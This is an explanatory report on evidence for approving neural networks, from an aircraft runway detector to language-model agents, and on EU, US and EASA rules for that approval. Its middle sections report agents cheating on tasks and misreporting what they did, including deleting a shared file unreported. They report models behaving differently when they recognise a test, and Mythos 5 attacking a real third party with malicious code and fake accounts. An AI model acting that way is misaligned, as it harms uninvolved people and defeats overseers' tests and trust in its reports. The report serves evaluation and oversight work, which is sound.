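| Matter | What supplier documents may settle | What the applicant must do |
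|---|---|---|
| Licence and development process (RU-01) | Licence terms, and the process the supplier followed | Judge whether the process is rigorous enough for the new assurance level |
| ODD (RU-01) | The conditions for which the supplier trained and tested | Compare the two ODDs, and test night, rain and grass |
| Performance (RU-01) | Whether the network is worth testing at all | Measure the miss rate on approaches from the new ODD |
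| Function and architecture (RU-02) | Input format and stated timing | Test with the aircraft's own camera and processor |
| Unused functions (RU-03) | A list of the network's outputs | Show that nothing on the aircraft uses reports of other aircraft |

Applicants will be most tempted to rely on documents for the performance row. The supplier may have tested 10,000 drone landings, but under other conditions, so those tests at most help to justify the assessor's prior confidence.

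The applicant also cannot tell whether its test pictures were in the supplier's training data. Disclosing that data would settle the question, but so would taking the pictures after the weights are fixed. If the supplier publishes the fingerprint of the weights in March and the applicant films its approaches in April, the network cannot have been trained on those pictures. The same order is needed after every update, because new weights have a new fingerprint.

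RU-03 is harder to apply to a network than to a program, where engineers can switch off the unwanted code. The runway network uses largely the same weights to find runways and other aircraft, so the applicant can disconnect an output but cannot switch off the weights that produce it. An aircraft standing on the runway might still affect whether the lamp lights, so the applicant has to test that case.

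### Legal powers to demand access

The EU has given its authorities strong powers over a different kind of product, general-purpose AI models such as those behind chatbots. Article 92 of the AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, lets the European Commission evaluate these models. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission's AI Office can do so if the information it requested is insufficient or if its scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risks. Providers who refuse access face fines.

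The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows that access to include weights, source code, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to stop logging what the evaluators do, which makes it harder to learn the tests and prepare for them. Outside experts must keep what they see confidential, and the Commission must consider any contracts they had with providers in at least the previous 12 months.

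For high-risk systems, the Act as passed in 2024 is more restrictive. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities access to documentation and data sets, but to source code only if they need it and if tests and documents have proved insufficient. The Act leaves civil aviation products largely to aviation law, so an assessor of the runway detector cannot use Article 92 to get the weights. The manufacturer's best chance of getting access is to write it into the purchase contract before signing.

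An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, says that independent evaluators of advanced models in the United States "survive on whatever access they can negotiate". Three proposals before Congress would change this for developers of the most advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any use, including internal use. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

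The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations instead. Congresswoman Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the July version of FRONTIER, which its sponsor has since revised, would require the largest developers to retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted material. A verifier could learn much from unredacted documents about how a company manages risk. The final law's definition of access would determine whether the verifier could also compute attacks from the weights.

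## General-purpose models and behaviour that changes under test

The American bills concern large language models, which developers train first to predict the next piece of a text and then to follow instructions. An agent is one of these models connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a task in many steps. Like any other large network, these models have weights that people cannot interpret, but the evidence that works reasonably well for a runway detector is also less reliable for them.

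Nobody can write a bounded ODD for a model that accepts any text, because no list of parameters can describe everything people will ask of it. Without those parameters, there are no pairs of conditions to count. Few of the model's requirements have a checkable right answer either. Whether a picture contains a runway can be checked, but an agent can free up disk space in many acceptable ways and many harmful ones, and somebody has to judge which it chose.

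Developers also replace these models every few months, and evidence about one version may be of little use in judging the next. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of one Anthropic model for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved third party in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1.

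An applicant can avoid some of these problems by seeking approval for one narrow use. If an airline uses a language model only to sort maintenance reports into 20 categories, the applicant can define an ODD, label a sample of reports and count the errors. That doesn't work for an agent that people use for whatever comes up.

### What a cheating rate supports

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one case, an agent asked to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it. The published share of runs in which the agent cheated,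 averaged over the 25 scenarios, is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These figures are good evidence that the models differ on these tasks, since all of them were tested on the same scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private to keep them out of training data. The figures also show that all three models can cheat. But Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios rather than drawing them at random from customers' requests, so 0.8% is not an estimate of how often Astra cheats in use.

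The average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. A mean of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from a rate of 0.8% in each, or from 20% in one and none in the other 24. If that one scenario is the shared cache, a company that uses the agent only to tidy shared storage should expect a cheating rate of 20%.

If the 25 scenarios had been a random sample of real tasks and an agent had cheated in none of them, it could still cheat on up to 11% of real tasks at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/25), by the rule for clean tests). Repeating the scenarios would not lower this limit, just as extra video frames of one approach would not.

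Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about settings with higher stakes. It may be, and it is a good reason to test those settings. But a low rate of cheating on small tasks gives no support to the conclusion that an agent can be trusted with large ones, though an applicant will find that conclusion more tempting than the warning.

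Small changes in the setting or instructions can greatly change how often models cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Explicit prohibitions and a threat of failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more when told not to.

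Cheating also distorts the results of tests meant to measure something else. Under the ordinary instructions in Kouremetis's study, models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some cheated by finding the published solution online, for instance. An assessor who saw only the pass rate would overestimate the models' ability. The number of cheats is also uncertain. The US standards agency NIST warns that its own review of test records may have missed some, and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers both human inspection and judging by language models potentially unreliable. Efroni therefore builds known loopholes into the tasks, so that a program can detect whether an agent used them. This makes the count more reliable, but only for the loopholes that the testers planted.

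### The assumption at risk

Estimating a failure rate from tests assumes that behaviour under test comes from the same distribution as behaviour in use. For the runway detector, this follows if the test approaches are a random sample of real ones, because the network's output depends only on the picture. A language model's input may also contain clues that the model is being tested, and its output may depend on those clues.

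Let a be the failure rate when the model treats the situation as a test, and b the rate when it does not. If it treats a share r of test runs and a share s of real tasks as tests, then:

failure rate in tests = r × a + (1 − r) × b

failure rate in use = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a model never fails when it treats the situation as a test, fails 1% of the time otherwise, and recognises 90% of tests. Its failure rate in tests is then 0.1%. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.1 Sol (the developer's report on its tests of the model), cited by Järviniemi and colleagues, reports that the model's reasoning showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of OpenAI's internal use. If we take 0.76% as the share of real use that the hypothetical model treats as a test, its failure rate in use is 0.99%, about ten times the rate in tests.

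The formulas also separate noticing a test from acting differently because of it. If a equals b, the measured rate is right even if the model recognises every test. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that treats its surroundings as simulated may take harmful actions that it would avoid in real use. A model that recognises a test of its conduct may instead avoid harmful actions only during the test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore track these two kinds of recognition separately.

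### Evidence that models recognise tests

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Random guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92.

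The result shows that a model can detect differences between the two kinds of transcript, but the clue it uses may be trivial. A newer benchmark, *EvalDetectBench* (2026), improves on the design by collecting fresh test transcripts from each model instead of reusing another model's. Of its 746 transcripts, 413 come from tests (315 of them chats) and 333 from real use (145 of them agents at work). Someone who labelled every chat a test and every agent transcript real, using no other clue, would be right for 460 of the 746, or 62%. Scores for chats and agents should therefore be reported separately.

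Neither design shows that models behave differently in tests, because the researchers asked the question outright. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research. They trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert rule-breaking, which fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs. After training, the model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it was being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers added such mentions to the reasoning and more common when they removed them, so part of the improvement probably came from the model recognising the tests.

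### Replaying a test that went wrong

In July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with a connection to the real internet. The model submitted malicious code to an unrelated programmer's project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was attacking as part of the exercise.

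In October, AISI published replays of the incident, in which the model had continued from a summary of earlier work. Järviniemi and colleagues edited that summary, removing misleading words such as "persona" and adding up to 16 statements indicating that the programmer was real and uninvolved. A simulator without internet access responded to the model's actions. Mythos 5 kept attacking in all 25 runs that included all 16 statements, and in 3 of 25 when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". When asked separately, however, the model generally answered that the attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models compared showed this gap between answers and actions, although rewording the question reduced or eliminated it for some of them. An assessor should therefore not accept a model's answers about what is harmful as evidence of what it will do.

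The team then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises:

| Model | Runs that tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
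| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither zero is conclusive, though the one for Opus 5.5 is more reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked impractical, so its rate might rise where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped for the right reason, but the newer Anthropic models also mentioned that they might be in a test of their conduct far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about this. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs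 its reasoning stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test and calculating the rate from the rest may still leave runs in which it recognised the test without saying so. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct in 45% of cases. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but the written reasoning may also leave out recognition that affects behaviour. That possibility is the main reason for looking inside the model.

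### Probes and interventions

As a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. To build the simplest kind, engineers collect activations from two known kinds of text, such as tests and real use, and fit a weighted sum that is high for one and low for the other. If tests are the high-scoring kind, a high score on a new text means that the model's activations resemble those for tests, whatever its written reasoning contains.

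This does not show that the resemblance affects behaviour, so engineers also change the activations directly. Suppose two activations average (0.9, 0.2) in tests and (0.3, 0.2) in real use. The engineers subtract the difference, (0.6, 0), while the model runs, so that (0.8, 0.5) becomes (0.2, 0.5), and see whether the model behaves worse. They should repeat the experiment with random changes of the same size, because any disturbance can make a model misbehave.

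Anthropic used interventions of this kind before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to the system card, the model mentioned being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. Suppressing internal representations linked to test recognition made misaligned behaviour somewhat more common in some cases, though usually no more common than in earlier models. This suggests that recognising tests explained some of the model's good results but not most of them, which tests of behaviour alone could not have shown.

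*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) measured how well probes find deceptive responses. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses in the test sets. If 1 in 10,000 responses were deceptive in use, a million responses would include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would flag about 97 of those and about 10,000 honest responses, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

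A probe that detects no deception is even harder to interpret. Engineers can measure its miss rate only on kinds of deception they already know how to produce and label, and a model might represent other kinds differently. Interventions have a similar weakness. If suppressing one representation of "test" changes nothing, the model's behaviour may not depend on whether it is being tested, or the model may have a second representation that the engineers did not find. If the behaviour does change, that can mislead too, because the intervention may put the model into a state that never occurs in use.

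### Is this evidence ready for regulators?

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers need to be able to read a model's internal workings before models become overwhelmingly powerful. Test recognition makes this more pressing, because recognisable tests cannot distinguish a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test from one that always behaves well. Making tests more realistic helps, but testers then need to know whether the model still recognises them, and Järviniemi and colleagues concede that they relied heavily on reasoning and answers from the models they were investigating, which they had no clear way to verify.

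Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was more sceptical in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He expects these methods to be useful as one safeguard among several, but not to provide high confidence that a model is safe. Regulators also have no standard for how accurate a probe must be or how to validate it for a new model. A developer could also try many probes and report only one that gave a reassuring result.

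Each view seems right about a different use of the evidence. If suppressing test recognition makes a model misbehave, and random changes of the same size do not, the assessor has a strong reason to distrust the test results. If the model's behaviour does not change, the assessor has learned much less, and should not accept fewer or weaker tests because of it.

An applicant can make a negative result more informative by showing that the method finds faults known to be there. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, failed. The successful teams could search the training data as well as the activations, so their success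 cannot be attributed to interpretability alone. An assessor could ask for the same exercise on a copy of the applicant's model, with a fault chosen by someone outside the team that looks for it.

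## Limiting the harm from failures that testing missed

Tests, proofs and probes can all miss a dangerous failure. An applicant can prepare for this by relying less on the network for safety. Engineers surround it with simpler components that they can verify by ordinary methods, so that the network can fail without causing an accident.

### A monitor, a switch and a backup

The best-developed version of this strategy is runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the system in use and a switch hands control to a simple backup when the monitor detects danger. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced control systems, until engineers can prove more about neural networks. The relevant industry standard is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft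 Systems* (2021), from the standards organisation ASTM. ASTM wrote it with drones in mind but expects that parts of it may suit crewed aircraft.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the design from a draft of that edition. Four conventional components surround the network:

| Component | Task |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks that incoming data are valid and consistent before the other components use them |
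| Safety monitor | Continuously compares the behaviour of the network, or of the whole aircraft, with limits set in advance |
| Switch | Passes on the output of either the network or the backup |
| Recovery function | Serves as the backup, which keeps the aircraft in a safe state |

The monitor, switch and backup need the assurance level that the network's task calls for. If the network guides an automatic landing, where a failure can be catastrophic, that level is A. The backup doesn't have to perform as well as the network, but it must be safe wherever the network operates.

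Cofer describes a design of this kind for collision avoidance, which Collins demonstrated with a test aircraft and a second aircraft as the intruder:

1. The intruder's broadcast position triggers an alert.
2. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose an avoidance route.
3. A separate program predicts the intruder's path and the aircraft's own path under each proposal.
4. The program assesses whether each route keeps the aircraft well clear of the intruder.
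5. A selector sends one of the two routes to the flight controls.

The program in steps 3 and 4 can be ordinary code because it only has to predict paths and measure the distance between them, not find a good route. The demonstrations included a deliberately defective network. This tests the safeguard better than flights with a good network, in which the monitor may never have to act.

The network's own failure rate still matters when a safeguard is in place. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous route once in 1,000 flying hours, and the safeguard fails to correct 1 in 10,000 of these. The aircraft then flies a dangerous route once in 10 million hours. If a retrained network proposes dangerous routes once in 10 hours, the aircraft flies one once in 100,000 hours. ASTM lists as a benefit that developers can update the network after approval with little change to the approval itself, but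 an assessor should still ask for a new failure rate after each update.

### Detecting danger early enough

The argument for runtime assurance holds only if the monitor can detect danger without the network's help and early enough for the backup to act. Nagarajan and colleagues require the applicant to check this at every point of the network's intended operation. If no monitor can detect misbehaviour at some point, or no backup can keep the aircraft safe, the applicant must develop one that can or prohibit operation at that point.

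*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing aircraft steered using a neural network that estimates the position of the centreline from camera images. Monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline using satellite navigation, a conventional line-finding program and inertial sensors, and the system can make the aircraft slow down or stop. To provoke errors, the team trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors did not rely on the network's estimate, so they did not share its error, and they intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

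Some invented figures show how to set the limit at which the monitor acts. An aircraft taxis at 10 metres per second and drifts 1 metre sideways for every 10 metres forward. After a delay of 1 second it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it stops after 10 + 25 = 35 metres, having drifted 3.5 metres. If it must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, and the monitor's estimate may be wrong by 1 metre, the monitor must trigger a halt when it estimates that the aircraft is 8 − 3.5 − 1 = 3.5 metres from the centreline. At half the speed, the aircraft drifts only 1.1 metres while stopping, so the limit rises to 5.9 metres. Slowing down first therefore avoids some unnecessary halts, which is useful because an aircraft standing on a runway is itself a hazard.

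An abrupt switch to the backup can also interrupt a manoeuvre that needed only a small correction. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that blends the two commands instead. The program repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup took over immediately. A state counts as safe if the backup would keep the aircraft within all limits and bring it to a stable condition, such as level flight. As the aircraft nears the edge of this safe region, the backup's share of the command rises from 0 towards 1.

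The team flew a modified F-16 fighter through 14 scenarios in which a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and location. The limits held every time. The safeguard was supervising a person in these flights, but it works from the aircraft's state and a command, so it could supervise a network in the same way. Fourteen tests without a failure are weak evidence by themselves, because even if they were a random sample, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% at 95% confidence. Most of the assurance has to come from the mathematical guarantee, which is only as reliable as the aircraft model it is based on.

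### A table of right answers

A stronger safeguard is possible when engineers already have the right answers. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied two simplified collision-avoidance systems for which a table gives the correct advice at every point on a grid of situations. They estimated that a full table-based system would need at least 4 gibibytes of memory, too much for current avionics, so they trained networks to reproduce the tables. They compared the networks with the tables at every grid point and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. In use, a program first looks for a stored correction and runs the network only if there is none.

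The networks were right at 99.65% of grid points in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. The vertical system needed roughly 800,000 corrections, after which its advice matched the table at every grid point. With corrections included, the horizontal system occupied about 5 mebibytes and the vertical system about 223.

The guarantee covers only situations at the grid points. The program rounds any situation between them to the nearest point, so if the points were 100 feet apart, it would treat an altitude difference of 149 feet as 100 feet. The original systems interpolated between neighbouring points instead. An applicant would have to show separately that rounding is safe and that the table itself gives good advice.

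### When no simpler program can find the runway

A simple monitor can check that the camera is working or that the aircraft is at a plausible height. It can't look up whether the network's answer is right, because no table lists every possible camera picture and whether it contains a runway. To check the answer from the picture, the monitor would have to find the runway itself, and Adelard points out that a conventional program that could do this would make the network unnecessary. Cofer similarly questioned in 2020 whether monitors and backups can be easier to verify than the network.

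Sometimes the monitor can use a different source of information. Satellite navigation and a database of runways can establish whether a runway should be in view, much as the taxiing monitors located the aircraft without the network. This check would catch the network mistaking a canal for a runway, but it would not help if a grass strip were missing from the database or someone jammed the satellite signal. And the more situations the second source can handle, the less reason there is to install the network.

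Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, is to detect pictures unlike the training data and ignore the network's answers for them. Many such detectors use the network's own activations or outputs, so they may share its weaknesses. Detecting unfamiliar pictures also does not reliably catch errors, since the network may handle a new airport perfectly and still miss a familiar runway at dusk. Adelard advises against relying heavily on these detectors, and warns that a network's "confidence value" is not a probability and should not be used in reliability calculations.

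A detector can still be useful, depending on how much disruption an alarm causes. Suppose 10 of 10,000 approaches involve unfamiliar conditions, and the network misses the runway on half of those. A detector that flags 90% of unfamiliar approaches and 1% of ordinary ones would reduce the unflagged misses from 5 to about 0.5, but it would also raise about 100 false alarms. With a warning lamp, the pilot would only have to glance out of the window at each false alarm, but with automatic landing, the false alarms could lead to 100 abandoned approaches.

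Both percentages apply only to the kinds of unfamiliar input used to measure them. A developer who tunes the detector on fog and snow should therefore test it on something else, such as smoke or a dirty lens. An assessor should give little weight to a detection rate measured on the same conditions used for tuning.

### Two networks that check each other

If no simple program can check a network, a second network might be able to. Dmitriev and colleagues took this approach with their level C sign reader, and each of its two networks had to meet only level D.

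The team tried to make the networks fail differently by requiring different network designs, data sets, programming languages, hardware and developers. Each network draws a box around the sign and names its type. The system gives an output only if the names match and the boxes overlap enough. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The team set the minimum at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, which does not establish how many wrong outputs get through. At that minimum, two equal boxes pass even when one is shifted sideways from the other by half its width, because their overlap is one third.

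Much of the case for level C depends on the two networks rarely making the same mistake. The team analysed 23 additional objectives and justified five of them, including those on traceability and statement coverage, by pointing to the architecture. But the study did not measure how often the networks fail together. They also had more in common than the list of differences suggests. Both learned from simulated images, and the same written requirements governed both data sets. The requirements named three airports and four times of day (dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk), so neither network had to learn from night images.

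Shared failures greatly reduce the benefit of a second network. Suppose two runway detectors each miss the runway on 1 approach in 1,000, and the lamp lights if either detects it. If their misses are independent, both miss on 1 approach in a million (0.001 × 0.001). If a tenth of each detector's misses are shared, both miss on about 1 approach in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

Two detectors can share a tenth of their misses even if they have no code or data in common. Suppose glare occurs on 1 approach in 100, and each detector misses the runway on a tenth of those approaches and on no others. Each then misses 1 in 1,000 overall. Even if their failures in glare are independent, both miss the runway on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of approaches, or 1 in 10,000.

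To measure shared failures, the applicant runs both detectors on the same labelled approaches and counts how often each fails alone and how often both fail. If each detector misses the runway on 100 of 100,000 approaches, and both miss it on 10, the shared proportion is 10%. Independent detectors would be expected to produce only 0.1 joint misses, so the applicant cannot claim independence. Finding no joint misses would not prove independence either. By the rule for clean tests, it would support a claim that the joint miss rate is no higher than about 1 in 33,000. Supporting a claim of 1 in a million would take about 3 million approaches with no joint misses.

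Testing in difficult conditions can reveal sooner whether two detectors tend to fail together. The applicant collects approaches on which the first detector failed and runs the second on them. If the second misses the runway on 10% of these approaches but only 0.1% of all approaches, the detectors' failures are clearly not independent. Giving the second detector a sensor that does not need visible light, such as radar, would probably reduce shared failures more than writing it in a different programming language would.

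The rule for combining the answers affects which errors become rarer. If the lamp lights when either detector reports a runway, the system misses fewer runways but can make up to twice as many false reports. If both must agree, as in the sign reader, the system makes fewer false reports but gives no answer more often. An assessor should ask which error is more dangerous and whether the rule reduces it.

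### Giving the network less to do

The applicant can also limit how much depends on the network. Adelard distinguishes four levels of autonomy, here with examples for the runway network:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Information | A screen shows the network's score beside the camera picture |
| Advice | A message suggests that the pilot abandon the approach |
| Limited control | The network can change the heading by at most 2 degrees |
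| Full autonomy | The network plans and flies the landing |

Conventional code can enforce the 2-degree limit whatever the network does. The applicant then has to show that every permitted sequence of corrections is safe. Adelard adds that this safety argument alone does not justify using a network, since a random number generator within the same limits would be just as safe. The applicant must also show that the network does the job better than a conventional alternative.

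Fixed limits matter even more for an agent that can run commands, because nobody can list every sequence of actions it might take. Adelard expects that monitoring a fully autonomous system would mostly detect unsafe states after they arise. Restricting the agent's permissions can prevent unsafe actions in the first place. For example, an agent that tidies a shared cache cannot delete another team's file if its account lacks permission to delete it.

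Adelard suggests that early adopters start with uses that don't affect safety. The runway network could first run on ordinary flights without showing its output to the pilot. Images from these flights are fairly easy to label, because an aircraft that lands must have had a runway ahead of it, and its recorded positions show when the runway was in the camera's view. If the results are good enough, the manufacturer could switch on the lamp for daylight approaches, and later for dusk and night. Each stage should have a pass mark fixed in advance and last long enough to include different seasons and airports.

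Recording has to continue after the last stage, because lenses get dirty, sensors age and airlines change their routes. The applicant should also decide in advance when to withdraw the network. Suppose the rule is to switch it off after 16 misses within a block of 10,000 approaches. A network exactly at its limit of 1 miss in 1,000 would reach 16 misses in about 5% of blocks, and one that has deteriorated to 3 in 1,000 would do so in almost every block. A fleet that flies 500 approaches a day takes 20 days to complete a block, so pilots might experience many misses before the rule takes effect. That is tolerable if the network only controls a lamp, but if it is used for automatic landing, a single dangerous error should be enough to suspend use.

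Withdrawing the network is realistic only if the aircraft can operate without it. An airline that has stopped training pilots to land without the network may be unable to switch it off.

### When the check is a person

In many of these arrangements, the last safeguard is a person who is supposed to notice the network's mistakes. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a machine-learning autopilot with two backups, a conventional recovery function and then the pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) also counts a human safety pilot among three safeguards, but notes that the pilot is the only one whose response is not deterministic.

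The person may be unreliable too. Adelard calls overreliance on AI a widely recognised problem. Operators may trust a system too much because it did well on easy cases or used to work well, and they may ignore a real alarm after too many false ones. Sometimes automation has to rescue the person instead. Singletary and colleagues note that fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard manoeuvres, and automatic ground-collision avoidance then levels the wings and pulls the aircraft up.

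Human checks can still be useful despite this objection, but the assessor should treat the person like any other monitor. The pilot must be able to detect the error without the network's help and in time to act. Pilots can also fail in the same conditions as the network. Suppose a pilot overlooks 1 in 100 false runway reports in clear conditions but half of them when looking into glare. If the network makes most of its false reports in glare, the pilot will catch only about half of them.

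A practical simulator test will probably make pilots look more reliable at catching errors than they are in service. An applicant could insert errors into simulator sessions, and if pilots caught all 299 of 299 errors, the result would support a claim that they overlook at most 1 in 100. But pilots who meet an error every few minutes stay alert. If errors occur on 1 approach in 1,000 in service, presenting 299 errors at that rate would take about 299,000 simulated approaches.

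Changing the procedure may achieve more than telling pilots to be careful. If the pilot has to report the runway in sight before the lamp shows its result, the lamp cannot influence what the pilot sees. Waiting for the report takes a few seconds, so this procedure suits a lamp during an approach but not an automatic system in the last moments before touchdown.

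## What regulators accept today

Neither Europe nor the United States has finished writing rules for neural networks in aircraft, so applicants have to agree with the regulator on what evidence to provide for each project. EASA has published a detailed method and a limit on how critical the network may be. The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. Medical devices and automated cars already go through binding approval procedures, which rely heavily on testing the finished product.

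### EASA's W-shaped process

According to EASA's 2024 concept paper, learning assurance has to show that the applicant has found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough, generalises and is robust.

Engineers often draw the development of ordinary avionics as a V. They work down the left side from the requirements to the code, then up the right side from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. EASA adds a second V for the data and the training, which makes a W. For the runway detector, the steps would be:

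1. The manufacturer derives the network's requirements from those of the landing system, including its ODD and the quality of the data.
2. It collects and labels pictures and divides them into separate sets for training, tuning and testing.
3. It chooses a network design and trains the network.
4. It verifies the trained model on the test set, which completes the first V.
5. It converts the model for the aircraft's processor.
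6. It verifies the converted model, integrates it with the rest of the system, and checks the result against the requirements from step 1.

The camera, the lamp and other conventional parts go through their own V at the same time. Engineers also move backwards through the W. If the network fails at dusk in step 4, they may return to step 2 for more pictures.

Developing the network can create new requirements. Suppose the developer finds that the detector works only if a program sharpens each picture first. The landing system's original requirements didn't include sharpening, but a fault in that program could make the network miss every runway. EASA wants the applicant to pass such "derived" requirements back to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

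EASA also asks for explanations of how the network produces its results, with different detail for engineers and for pilots. It accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective. They must then reduce the remaining risk another way, such as with a runtime monitor.

### The limit at level C

EASA will initially accept only networks at assurance level C or below. It explains that experience with its guidance is still limited and that nobody has yet established how an applicant could meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, the limit is level D.

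This limit is separate from EASA's scale for how much authority the AI has. At Level 1 the system assists a person who makes every decision. At Level 2 it can act by itself while a person oversees it and can override it, and at Level 3 it has full authority. The runway lamp is a Level 1 system with a minor failure condition, so EASA could consider it. An automatic landing system that a pilot supervises may be only Level 2. But its worst failure is catastrophic, which calls for assurance level A, so EASA would refuse it however attentive the pilot is.

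EASA adds that applicants should not reduce the assurance level of items within the part of the system that contains the network. As written, this rule seems to exclude Dmitriev and colleagues' argument that a level C sign reader could use two different networks at level D each, and to require level C for both. It also makes it harder to justify a network at level C by surrounding it with a monitor and a backup at level A. Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret the rule to mean that the network gets no credit for being a small part of a larger system. A monitor can still make the aircraft safer, but for now an applicant should not count on it to bring automatic landing within EASA's limit.

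The concept paper is not binding in itself, but it affects an applicant when EASA writes the paper's objectives into the special conditions for a particular project. EASA reported in its 2023 roadmap that it was already doing this.

### The proposed European rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first draft rules on AI. EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act, whose Article 108 requires aviation rules to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The draft covers systems at Levels 1 and 2.

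The proposal keeps the cautious approach of the concept paper. In Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA confirms that the proposal would initially limit criticality and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers could still retrain a network on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change. Organisations would also have to define measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations, and keep records that an investigator can trace.

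None of this binds applicants yet. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will then connect the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA had planned that proposal for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA's terms of reference list a wide range of regulations to amend, including those on pilot licensing, air traffic services and aerodromes.

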